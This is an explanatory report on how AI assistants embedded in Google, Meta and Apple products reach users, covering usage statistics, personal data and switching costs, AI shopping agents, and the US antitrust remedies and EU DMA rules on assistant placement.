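This calculation assumes that every search has the same chance of producing an AI Overview, whoever makes it. But someone who uses Google mainly to find their bank's website will rarely see one. Suppose the rate is 75% for half of users and 5% for the other half, which still averages 40%. If each user makes 20 searches, about 18% of users would see no AI Overviews, thousands of times more than the simple formula predicts.

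DemandSage's *50 AI Overviews Statistics 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that 58% of US adults encountered an AI summary in Google. This matches the Pew Research Center's March 2025 study, which recorded the browsing of 900 adults. They made about 69,000 Google searches, an average of 77 each, and 18% of these produced a summary. The other 42% of adults never saw one, because some people search very little and others search for things that don't trigger a summary. If searches and summaries had been spread evenly, practically everyone would have seen one.

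Google Search has more than 3 billion users, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). The 2.5 billion figure for AI Overviews therefore mostly measures how many people use Search in places where Google has switched the feature on.

### Being shown AI, reading it, asking it and relying on it

Pew's 58% is the best measure of the share of people *shown* an AI answer, because it comes from what appeared in their browsers instead of what they remembered. When Pew collected the data, searches triggered AI answers less than half as often as they do now, so the share is probably higher today.

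It is harder to establish whether people read the answer, but surveys can at least show whether they noticed it. In a survey of six countries, including the US, Britain and Japan, 54% of respondents said they had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher 2025, *Generative AI and News Report 2025*). In a Pew survey of US adults in August 2025, 65% said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Both figures would miss people who overlook an AI Overview or take it for an ordinary extract from a website, but would include people who noticed one and scrolled past it.

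Asking an assistant something leaves a better record of use than seeing an AI answer, since a person has to type or speak. In the six-country survey, 34% of respondents had used a generative AI tool in the past week, compared with 54% who had seen an AI search answer. ChatGPT users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is about 25 messages a week for each of its 700 million weekly users. In nearly half of the messages, users asked for information or advice, and in another 40% they gave ChatGPT a task.

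Google does not publish a similar number for AI Mode, and the available evidence conflicts. PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026) reports Google's statement that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, which would be more than a sixteenfold increase over a year. Drecksler's *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026) reports that Similarweb's estimate of visits rose only from 126 million in June 2025 to 279 million in May 2026. Similarweb thinks use has levelled off, but Google counted over a billion monthly users that May, and each of them must have visited at least once. Similarweb's estimate must therefore leave out most AI Mode use, perhaps in other countries or in Google's phone app, so it can't show whether growth has stopped.

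Google's own figures suggest that people are using the Gemini app more often. Between May 2025 and May 2026, its monthly users grew about 2.3-fold and its daily requests more than sevenfold, so the average user made roughly three times as many requests. Daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while monthly users doubled. Rijo notes that Google gave no figure for daily use when it announced the billion users in October.

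To measure how much people rely on an assistant's answers, we would need to know how often they act on one without checking it, which no count of users or messages can show. Time spent is a rough substitute. In November 2025, people who used ChatGPT's app spent 17 minutes a day in it and Gemini users about 11, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If OpenAI's figures leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT, they overstate how much a typical new user's use grows.

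People seem to rely much less on AI Overviews. In Pew's August survey, only 6% of those who had seen AI summaries trusted them a lot, although about half had at least some trust. Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews were increasing searches of the kinds that show them by over 10%. This could be because people like the answers and come back with more questions, or because some of them have to search again when the answer doesn't help.

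### When people have to opt in

Meta offers its users an AI agent, Muse, but they have to sign up for it. Veiga reported that Muse had more than 10 million accounts by 21 October 2026, six weeks after its launch. It was then available only in the US and Canada. Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users worldwide, so Muse accounts equalled about 0.3% of that number.

That percentage makes Muse look less popular than it was, because most of those 3.64 billion people could not get it. Facebook alone had about 205 million daily users in the US and Canada at the end of 2023, when Meta last published the number, and 10 million is about 5% of that. But the 10 million figure counts accounts rather than daily users, so it may include people who signed up once and never returned.

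The comparison shows that a huge existing audience doesn't turn into users within weeks when people have to take a step themselves. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from that step, because Muse was also new, it prompts people to connect things like their e-mail, and not everyone wants an agent that can spend money. People sometimes opt in quickly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT, which had no existing platform behind it, reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

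Google offers a closer comparison because it has several kinds of AI features. Pichai said in July that more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube on the page where they watch videos in June 2026. YouTube has over 3 billion users, so fewer than 5% had used it, about the same as the more generous estimate for Muse. AI Mode, which people could open with one tap in Search, had a billion users, and AI Overviews, which they did not have to open, had 2.5 billion. These products differ in age, availability and usefulness, but the pattern fits Similarweb's view that people accept AI more readily when it is part of something they already do.

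### What still slows it down

Language is a smaller barrier to using embedded AI than it was. AI Overviews worked in 40 languages by July 2025. In May 2026 Google extended Personal Intelligence, which lets AI Mode use a person's own data, to 98 languages and nearly 200 countries, according to SEOWorth's *Google AI Mode Passes 1 Billion Monthly Users* (2026).

Regulation can cause longer delays. Meta AI did not reach the European Union until March 2025, a year and a half after its US launch, and Meta blamed the EU's complex regulations. Age limits also keep some people out. In an August 2026 settlement with 48 US states, Meta agreed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts, Veiga reported. The settlement was about social media and mental health, but a child without an Instagram account also can't use the assistant inside it.

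The cost of running AI limits which models people get more than whether they get one at all. From 9 October 2026, free users of the Gemini app could use only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they previously had. Google gave no reason, but cost is the obvious one. Gemini 4 Argon, released four days later, is available to consumers only on paid plans, both in the app and in AI Mode. Most of the people who use Gemini, who may number a billion, are therefore not using Google's best model.

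Some people also try to avoid AI. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* describes using a browser extension called Bye Bye, Google AI to hide AI Overviews, and notes that Google has no official setting to turn them off. It also questions how many of the 2.5 billion users simply don't know how to avoid them. Google does have a "Web" filter that shows only links, but people have to select it for each search.

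### One change reaches everyone

Embedded assistants run mostly on the company's servers, so the company can change them for everyone without waiting for people to install an update. On 19 May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and made it the default model in AI Mode worldwide. By early September AI Mode was using Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had replaced the model for more than a billion people twice in under four months, and most of them probably didn't notice.

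OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT just as quickly. But people encounter ChatGPT only when they open it, whereas Google can also change how often its users encounter AI, even if their habits stay the same. If Semrush's figures are right, Google cut the share of searches with an AI Overview by more than a third between July and November 2025, then roughly tripled it by July 2026.

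## Who holds the relationship with the user

AI Mode users kept the same account, page and history each time Google replaced the product's model. These are part of the user relationship, and the table shows who controls each of the relationship's five parts in four products. Siri AI is the rebuilt Siri that Apple released in September 2026.

| | Google Search | Meta AI in WhatsApp | Siri AI on an iPhone | ChatGPT app |
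|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Google, though people can search without one | Meta, through a phone number | Apple | OpenAI, though people can chat without one |
| Screen | Google on the results page; the browser's maker decides which search engine opens by default | Meta | Apple | OpenAI inside the app; Apple or Google on the rest of the phone |
| History and personal data | Google, plus Gmail and Photos if the user connects them | Meta holds chats with the assistant but can't read personal messages | The user's devices and iCloud, Apple's online storage | OpenAI, plus any services the user connects |
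| Choice of supplier | Google, which uses Gemini | Meta, which uses its own models | Apple, which uses models developed with Google; users can ask for ChatGPT | OpenAI, which uses its own models |
| Payment | Advertisers and subscribers pay Google | Advertisers pay Meta | Customers pay Apple for the phone and for extra iCloud storage | Subscribers and advertisers pay OpenAI |

OpenAI comes close to holding all five parts in its own app, but it depends on Apple when the app runs on an iPhone. Apple decides what the side button opens and which data an app may read. It also usually takes a commission on in-app subscriptions, so it can make money from an assistant that competes with its own. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) cites Bloomberg's suggestion that Apple could earn more from these subscriptions by connecting other chatbots to Siri.

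### How personal context raises the cost of leaving

An assistant that knows someone's plans, family and past questions needs less explanation and gives more useful answers. A more capable assistant without this knowledge may be less useful to that person at first.

Suppose a user's current assistant is worth $8 a month to them, with $3 of that coming from what it knows about them and $5 from everything else. A rival is better at everything else, so it is worth $6 a month before it knows anything about the user. If its monthly value rises by $0.50 each month as it learns about them, up to $9, the user is worse off for the first four months and takes eleven months to come out ahead overall. Many people would not wait that long.

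This assumes that the rival can eventually learn the same things. It can if the context comes from conversations with the assistant, because the user will have new ones with the rival. It can also reach some data held elsewhere. ChatGPT, for example, can search a person's Gmail if they connect the account. But an outside app can't read their chats in Apple's Messages or WhatsApp. If $2 of the $3 comes from data the rival can't reach, the rival never gets above $7 and the user has no reason to switch, even though the rival is the better assistant.

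Switching costs may not hurt users at first. In *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1995) describes how companies compete hard for new customers, then charge more once those customers find it costly to leave. Free assistants fit the first stage of this pattern. In the second, companies could show more ads or tighten limits on free use, as well as raise prices.

### Google's Personal Intelligence and Gemini in Gmail

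Google introduced Personal Intelligence on 14 January 2026, first in the Gemini app for paying subscribers in the US. It can draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and past searches. The feature is off by default, and users choose which of these services to connect and can disconnect them later.

Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, described asking Gemini at a tyre shop for the tyre size of the family's minivan. Gemini found the size and suggested all-weather tyres because Google Photos contained pictures of family road trips. It also read the van's number plate from a photo and worked out the exact model from Gmail. An assistant without access to those services could have looked up tyre sizes, but Woodward would have had to supply the details about the van and the family's trips.

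AI Mode got its own version a week later, using Gmail and Photos. Someone shopping for a coat might see coats suited to cold, windy weather because their Gmail contains a confirmation for a March flight to Chicago.

Google says it does not train its models directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries, but it does train on some prompts and replies after taking steps to remove personal data. Since a reply can repeat an e-mail's contents, the protection depends on how well those steps work. Google also warned that Gemini could draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. For example, it might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that someone loves golf, when they were only there to watch their son play.

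Google had announced new Gemini features for Gmail six days before Personal Intelligence. Gemini can summarise a long e-mail thread for any user, and paying subscribers can ask it questions about their whole inbox, such as which plumber sent a quote last year. These features depend on a Gmail setting called "smart features", which is off by default in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan but on by default in most other places. Many people therefore got e-mail summaries automatically, although they had to opt in to Personal Intelligence.

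### Meta AI conversations and advertising

At Meta, information also flows from the assistant to the rest of the business. In October 2025 the company announced that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

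Meta already inferred interests from what people liked and followed, but a conversation can reveal much more. Asking which boots suit wide feet is a much stronger sign that someone is about to buy than following a hiking page. Google has long had this kind of information from searches, but Meta mostly lacked it because people rarely go to Instagram to describe what they need.

Meta says it does not use AI conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership to target ads. Its use of other AI conversations for personalization did not initially apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their ad preferences, but they could keep new conversations out of the system entirely only by avoiding Meta's AI. AI conversations in WhatsApp affect what people see on Facebook and Instagram only if they have linked their WhatsApp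 account to Meta's Accounts Center, which connects a person's accounts across its apps.

### What Meta AI can read in WhatsApp

Ordinary WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta can't use their content for ads or give it to the assistant. But a user can share part of a conversation with Meta, including what other people wrote.

| What people do | What Meta can read |
|---|---|
| Write to each other | None of the text |
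| Write "@Meta AI" in a group | That message and the assistant's reply |
| Share a friend's message with Meta AI | The friend's message too |
| Ask for a summary of unread messages | Nothing, according to WhatsApp |
| Use an incognito chat with Meta AI | Nothing, according to WhatsApp |

The summaries rely on Private Processing. The phone sends its request through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta. The phone then checks that the receiving server is running software Meta has published for inspection, and encrypts the messages so that only this server can open them. The server works in a protected area of its processor that Meta's staff are not supposed to be able to look into. It writes the summary, sends it back and keeps no copy.

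This is weaker than ordinary end-to-end encryption, because a server has to open the messages to summarise them. Users must trust that the processor's protection works and that experts would notice a flaw in the software. It still protects messages much better than sending them to Meta AI in the usual way does.

WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting stops people in a chat from exporting it or using its messages for AI features, though they can still copy messages by hand. Users have less say over which company supplies the AI assistant, because Meta barred rival general-purpose chatbots from the app in January 2026. Competition authorities have challenged that policy.

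### Apple owns the screen, Google helps to make the model

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal to base Apple's next models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* puts the price at roughly $1 billion a year and says Siri AI runs on a custom Gemini model. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says instead that Apple used Gemini to train the models behind Siri. The customer doesn't see Google's name in either case. In its announcement, Apple calls the technology "the next generation of Apple Intelligence".

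Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 on 14 September, in English only. Apple added more languages on 26 October. According to Apple (2026), it can find a hotel confirmation in an old e-mail, answer questions about what is on the screen and carry out steps in several apps. The index it searches stays on the device. Larger requests go to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which Apple says do not store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple. Conversation history syncs through iCloud.

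Apple also sets the price of heavier use. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) announced daily limits on some AI features, such as image generation, and more use with most paid iCloud+ plans. Levytam's *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (2026) reported that a test version of iOS released in November added daily AI usage limits linked to the different iCloud+ plans. If more people pay for iCloud+ to use Siri, Apple receives the money.

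By providing Gemini for Siri, Google gets a large customer that helps pay for developing the model, and it keeps OpenAI from supplying the main model on the iPhone. It doesn't get the users' accounts or history, a place to show ads, or a chance to sell them a subscription. It could lose the contract without most iPhone owners noticing. In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari, which it could afford because it shows ads on searches. For Siri, Apple reportedly pays Google a fee, which it can stop paying when the deal ends.

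OpenAI's experience suggests that having its name on the screen doesn't help a supplier much either. Apple connected ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024. OpenAI said in a court filing that the integration had "dramatically underperformed" (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*). MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) points to the several steps users had to complete before using it. The feature was also available only on the newest iPhones, and OpenAI could train on requests only from users who linked a ChatGPT account, according to *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*.

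OpenAI had a reason to describe the results as poor. It did so in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's AI company accuses it and Apple of shutting out competitors, and a feature that few people use is less likely to have done that. Even so, Apple's next decision was bad for OpenAI. In the previous version of the Mac's software, Siri offered to pass a question to ChatGPT when that might help. MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) reports that in macOS 27, ChatGPT answers only when the user asks for it. Apple had built a better Siri and no longer needed to send people elsewhere.

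Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (May 2026) reported that users would be able to choose between several outside AI services through connections that Apple's test software called Extensions. Pritchard's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (2026) noted that Extensions were missing from Apple's June announcements. They were also not open to the public when iOS 27 came out. At the end of September, the Mac had no setting to make even ChatGPT the default assistant.

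Much of the technical work seems to be done. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that a developer known as pdfu found hidden code that would let Anthropic's Claude appear in Siri the way ChatGPT does. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri-Unterbau*, adds that apps could even replace the server model behind Siri AI. If Apple opens this to everyone, users would choose the supplier, but Apple would still control the account, the screen and the terms on which suppliers take part.

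Apple has instead begun letting other companies' apps do more inside Siri. According to Levytam's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026), Apple released a developer preview in November that supports custom actions and multi-step tasks, and it will accept finished apps in the spring. A food delivery company could then let people order through Siri. It might gain orders, but some customers would stop opening its app, where it can show them offers and other restaurants.

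### When the assistant chooses the seller

Search results let the user choose among businesses. A user who asks an agent such as Meta's Muse to book a table for Friday may see only one restaurant, or a short list to approve. Other restaurants lose the booking without a chance to attract the customer, and may never learn that they were considered.

The company behind the assistant sets the rules for this choice. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that product results were not sponsored. But if several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI could rank them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, and they paid OpenAI a fee on those sales. OpenAI later let merchants use their own checkouts. In January 2026 Google announced a way for shoppers to pay retailers with Google Pay inside AI Mode. The retailer is still the legal seller, but the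 shopper does not have to visit its website.

Some sellers resist AI shopping agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon earns money from the ads and recommendations on its pages, which users may not see when an agent shops for them.

An assistant that compares many sellers should get users better deals, but sellers can adapt to it. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that asks several competing shopping platforms for an offer. Each offer has a true value *r* between 0 and 1, which the platform can exaggerate. The assistant sees *r* + λ(1 − *r*), where λ is 0 for an honest description and 1 for the greatest possible exaggeration. The assistant learns an offer's true value only if the user buys it.

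If the assistant believes platforms' descriptions of their own offers, every platform claiming the maximum value is an equilibrium, because no platform can gain by being the only honest one. The offers then look identical, so the assistant picks at random. Suppose the user's old platform offers something worth 0.6 and two new ones offer 0.9 and 0. A random pick is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than the user would get by staying with the old platform, even though one of the new platforms is better.

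The assistant can defend the user by remembering how much each platform exaggerated and subtracting that from its later claims. This takes many purchases, because each one tests only one platform. If each platform always exaggerates by the same amount and the assistant fully updates its record after every purchase, the average benefit is guaranteed to be at least zero after *n*/*G* purchases, where *n* is the number of platforms and *G* is what accurate comparison would add to the average purchase. With 20 platforms and a gain of 0.1, that is 200 purchases, or almost four years at one a week. Users may benefit sooner, but in a simulation based on Amazon data, their average results stayed below those from the original platform even with this defence.

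These records are also a form of personal context. In the model, the assistant keeps a separate record for each user, so someone who switches to a new assistant has to start with an empty one. A company that combined the records of all its users would need far fewer purchases from each, which would favour companies that already have many users.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) found a different weakness in a simulated market where AI agents bought from other agents. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Zheng and colleagues assume that the assistant at least tries to serve the user, but an owner that sells ads or takes a fee from merchants may have reasons to make its assistant favour some sellers.

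### Switching it off and taking the history along

Users can often stop an embedded assistant from using more of their data but can't remove the assistant itself. For example, they can disconnect Gmail from Personal Intelligence, but they can't permanently turn off AI Overviews or Meta AI in WhatsApp. They can, however, turn off Apple Intelligence in the phone's settings.

Some settings that turn off AI also turn off older features. For example, someone who disables smart features in Gmail to avoid Gemini's summaries also loses the tabs that separate promotions from personal mail. This makes it hard to tell how many people want the summaries, since some may keep them only to keep the tabs.

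People can download their history more easily than they can use it elsewhere. ChatGPT offers an archive of past conversations, and Google's Takeout service exports Gemini activity. In March 2026, Anthropic and Google introduced tools to import another assistant's saved memories about the user, and Google's could also import old chats. These tools might save the user in the earlier example several months of rebuilding context with a new assistant.

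Importing a user's history into a new assistant doesn't give it live access to their data. An imported file can include someone's preference for aisle seats, but it can't give Gemini access to the messages that arrive on their iPhone tomorrow. EU law gives people the right to transfer personal data they provided to one company to another, but this right doesn't cover everything the first company inferred from that data.

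### The companies' case for holding it together

Apple advertises its AI as "integrated into your apps, grounded in your context, and private at every step". To find a friend's restaurant recommendation, an assistant has to search the user's private messages, and one built into the phone's software can do this without sending all of them to another company. Apple also cited privacy when it left Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU at launch, saying it was looking for a way to preserve users' privacy and security there. Siri AI was available in the EU on Macs, which the EU's gatekeeper rules don't cover.

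Privacy is a good reason to restrict who can read a person's messages, but it doesn't explain all of the companies' choices. Apple could let users make ChatGPT their default for general questions without giving it access to their messages. Meta could offer a switch that removes its assistant from WhatsApp, which would reduce the data it receives.

Google's case rests more on convenience, and the tyre example shows the benefit can be real. It is less clear how much people value it. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users although OpenAI owned no e-mail service, messaging app or phone system, so most of them found it useful without the data that Google, Meta and Apple hold. ChatGPT's success without that data may be less relevant to agents, which need a calendar, a payment method and access to other apps before they can book anything.

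## Placement on phones and in browsers, and the orders that limit it

An agent can book a table only if the phone lets it open the booking app, and it can respond to its name only if the phone is listening for it. Apple controls both on the iPhone. On Android phones, Google writes the operating system, but a manufacturer such as Samsung decides which apps to install and which assistant is the default. Google therefore needs contracts with manufacturers to have Gemini installed or made the default, and it pays for some of these contracts.

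### How an assistant gets onto a phone

The simplest form of placement is preinstallation, where the app is already on the phone when the buyer first switches it on. It is worth more to be the default assistant, which opens when someone holds the power button or says a wake word such as "Hey Google". People can install ChatGPT on an Android phone and, on many models, set it to open with the power button. But they can't wake it by voice while the screen is off, because Google keeps that function for its own assistants.

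On Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, holding the side button opened Gemini instead of Samsung's own assistant, Bixby. In April 2025, a Google executive testified that Google had begun paying Samsung in January to preinstall Gemini. A Perplexity executive testified that Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity's assistant the default on new phones but that Motorola's contract with Google prevented this.

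A licence for one app can require a manufacturer to install others. Manufacturers can use the basic Android system for free, but they need a licence for Google's apps, and few people would buy a phone without the Play Store, where Android users get most of their apps. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes how this worked for search. To license the Play Store, a manufacturer had to put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstall the Chrome browser. It could still add a rival's browser, but manufacturers rarely install two apps that do the same job. A second contract gave the manufacturer a share of Google's search revenue if it preinstalled no rival search engine. Google could distribute an assistant the same way, by licensing Maps only to manufacturers that also install Gemini.

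Payments can exclude rivals even without such a licence. Suppose Google pays a manufacturer $10 a phone to make Gemini the default on all 10 million phones it sells, and nothing if any of them has a different default. A newcomer offers $15 a phone for 1 million of them. The manufacturer would gain $15 million by accepting but lose Google's $100 million, so the newcomer would have to offer more than $100 a phone. If Google instead had to pay for each phone separately, the manufacturer would lose only $10 million, and the newcomer would win with its $15 offer.

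### The August 2024 finding against Google

The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google over its search contracts in October 2020. After a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolization. A monopoly is legal in the US if a company wins it with a better product, but Mehta found that Google had kept its monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results partly through its contracts with Apple, Mozilla, Android manufacturers and mobile carriers.

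Google was paying more than $26 billion a year under contracts that made it the default search engine in the places where people made about half of all US searches. Apple, for example, could not choose a different default for private browsing in Safari, or one search engine for iPhones and another for Macs. Apple and Mozilla could still promote other search engines, but Judge Mehta considered the contracts exclusive because the default was by far the most efficient way to reach users.

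Google's payments for default placement harmed rivals by depriving them of searches they could learn from. A search engine improves by recording what people search for and which results they choose. Better results attract more users and bring in more ad revenue, which can pay for more defaults. Google received nearly 90% of US searches in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing about 6%. On Windows computers, where Microsoft makes Bing the default in its Edge browser, the extra searches helped Bing become almost as good as Google. Mehta also found that the payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine, and that investors avoided search start-ups because the start-ups had no good way to reach users.

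### How AI changed the remedy

Generative AI played almost no part in the 2023 trial but was central to the remedies hearing in spring 2025. In his remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". Because of it, he was strict about how Google distributes Gemini but more lenient about Google's payments for default placement.

Mehta was strict because chatbots that draw on search results do much the same job as a search engine, so they could threaten Google's monopoly. Google could respond by using the same kinds of contracts to distribute Gemini. Mehta wanted to prevent this, although he had not found that Google had a monopoly in AI.

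Mehta considered AI companies better able than earlier search rivals to bid against Google, because they had much more money. He called continued payments "more palatable" than they had been at the end of the first trial. He also feared that banning the payments would hurt companies that depend on Google's money, and that the effects could spread to the phone and browser markets. He therefore let Google keep paying, but said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

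Mehta also refused to make Google sell Chrome, because the evidence linking Google's dominance to the contracts was too weak to justify such a drastic step. He did not require screens asking users to choose a search engine, either.

### What the December 2025 judgment forbids and allows

The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025, and Mehta explained how he had settled the remaining disputes about its wording in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The judgment restricts how Google can distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and its AI products. It covers an AI product only if one of the product's main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics from public information, so it applies to Gemini but not to AI features that organise someone's photos or draft their e-mails. It also excludes devices that run ChromeOS, the operating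 system on Google's Chromebook laptops, because Chrome is a necessary part of them.

Google accepted that it could not make a licence for Maps or YouTube depend on installing Search or Chrome, but its proposed wording would have let it make the licence depend on installing Gemini. Google argued that Gemini, Maps and YouTube were not monopoly products and that Microsoft did something similar with Copilot. Judge Mehta replied that he had seen no evidence that Microsoft did this, and that the remedy was meant to let others compete, not to give Google the same freedom as its competitors. He called Google's proposal "self-defeating" and applied the same ban on tying to Gemini as to Search.

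The judgment also forbids Google from making a Play Store license conditional on installing Search, even if no contract states that condition. Google wanted the judgment to cover only agreements that contain the condition, which would have let it refuse a license to a manufacturer that would not install Search, as long as the requirement was never put in a contract.

Judge Mehta limited Google's placement contracts to one year so that rivals know when they can bid. He noted that partners had usually renewed in the past without seriously considering anyone else. Google had wanted contracts that could run for several years if the partner could leave each year without a penalty. The government warned that Google could still discourage partners from leaving, for instance with payments that rise every year. The limit applies to placement deals, so it probably does not affect Apple's multi-year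 contract to pay Google for the models behind Siri.

Google can't make its payment for the default on one device or entry point depend on getting the default on another. Apple could make Google the default in Safari and choose a different company for Spotlight, the search function on its devices. A manufacturer could sell the default on some of its phones to OpenAI and still take Google's payments for the rest. This removes the problem in the $100 example, but a newcomer is still at a disadvantage in a bidding contest, because Google can offer $16 for a phone if the newcomer offers $15.

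The government had also asked for a general ban on "any exclusive contract" for these products, to cover anything the specific rules did not. Mehta refused because a court order must specify what it forbids. If Google makes a new kind of exclusive deal, the government will have to return to court.

Google must also share search data and results with "qualified competitors". To qualify, a company has to meet security and privacy standards, pose no national security risk and have a plan to compete with Google in search or search ads. It must requalify every year. Mehta named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble qualifying.

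These competitors can get a one-time copy of certain data from Google's web index, plus data on how people use its search engine. They can also buy search results and text ads from Google for five years while they build their own systems. In the first year, they can use Google's results for at most 40% of their searches, and the limit falls each year after that. This could be valuable immediately to a chatbot that answers from search results, as AI Overviews do, because building its own index of the web would take years.

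### The appeals in the US

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) announced that the company was also asking the court to pause data sharing and syndication (the sale of search results to rivals) during the appeal. Google did not ask the court to pause the limits on its contracts. Its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed in May, challenges both the 2024 finding and the data-sharing and syndication remedies.

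Google mainly argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it had the best search engine and earned them the most money. An Apple executive testified that there was "no price" at which Microsoft could have won the default. The government answers that Google would hardly have paid $26 billion a year for defaults that nobody else could win, and that Google first sought exclusivity from Apple because it was worried about Yahoo. The payments suggest that Google feared losing something, though in later years it may have feared that Apple would move searches to its own search engine.

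Google's argument about causation is stronger. Google already had 80% of US searches in 2009, before the conduct at issue, and Mehta relied on his confidence that the contracts had contributed significantly to its later share without measuring how much. Google argues that a court should not order the same remedy when it is 80% sure a company illegally gained 5% of a market as when it is 80% sure the company gained 45%. The US Department of Justice says the law does not require this measurement, because nobody can reconstruct how search would have developed without a decade of these contracts. Requiring it would also make the longest violations the hardest to remedy, since a court would have more history to reconstruct.

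The two sides also disagree about whether Google should have to help AI companies. Google points out that AI chatbots did not exist when the government sued and that Mehta called AI "highly competitive". OpenAI reported a share of about 85%, so it doesn't seem to need Google's help to compete in chatbots. The government answers that the help is meant to restore competition in search, where chatbots could become serious rivals to Google. It adds that Google had proposed applying the contract limits to AI products.

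Google says it would not contest a ban on repeating the conduct if the 2024 finding against it stands. The rule against tying Gemini to Maps therefore seems likely to survive unless the appeals court overturns that finding. The data-sharing and syndication requirements are more vulnerable, because the court could uphold the finding and still remove them or limit them to companies that offer a search engine.

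The government has also appealed, because Mehta let Google keep paying for defaults. It argues that a 1961 Supreme Court decision against the chemical company DuPont requires courts to restore competition first and consider harm to other companies only when choosing between effective remedies. Mehta had acknowledged that Google's ability to pay more would give partners a reason to stay with it. The states make the same point in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, saying Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) also calls for a ban on the payments, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* presents eight experts' case for a stronger remedy.

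A ban on Google's payments might help Google, however. Suppose the default on a phone is worth $20 a year to Google and $12 to a newcomer. Google can win it by paying slightly more than $12, which leaves it almost $8. If Google can't pay, the newcomer might win with $1. But if half of users switch back to Google, Google earns $10 without paying anyone. Google does better under the ban if more than 40% of users switch back. The manufacturer loses most of its income from the default. Whether a ban would help rivals therefore depends heavily on how many people keep the default.

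The government says the court should act soon, before Google can use its search profits to hold off the new AI products. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026. The government's final brief of 21 October still listed no argument date, and the appeal was undecided in early December. Meanwhile, Google has told the trial court that the government is demanding measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The remedies are due to last six years, as PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) notes.

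### The EU's decision on Android

The European Commission instead started from what an assistant can do once it is on the phone. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special obligations on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Under the interoperability obligation, Google must give other companies' products access to the same Android functions its own products use. On 16 July 2026, after a six-month procedure, the Commission specified what this obligation requires for AI assistants.

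The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) sorts into four groups. Google may require certification for five of the features.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its name with the screen off | No |
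| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Search several apps at once | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware suggestions | Show a flight number during a call about the flight | Yes |
| Context | Live sensor data | Use the microphone, camera and screen continuously | No |
| Actions | Structured integration with apps | Send a message or schedule a meeting | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Order groceries by operating the shop's app | Yes |
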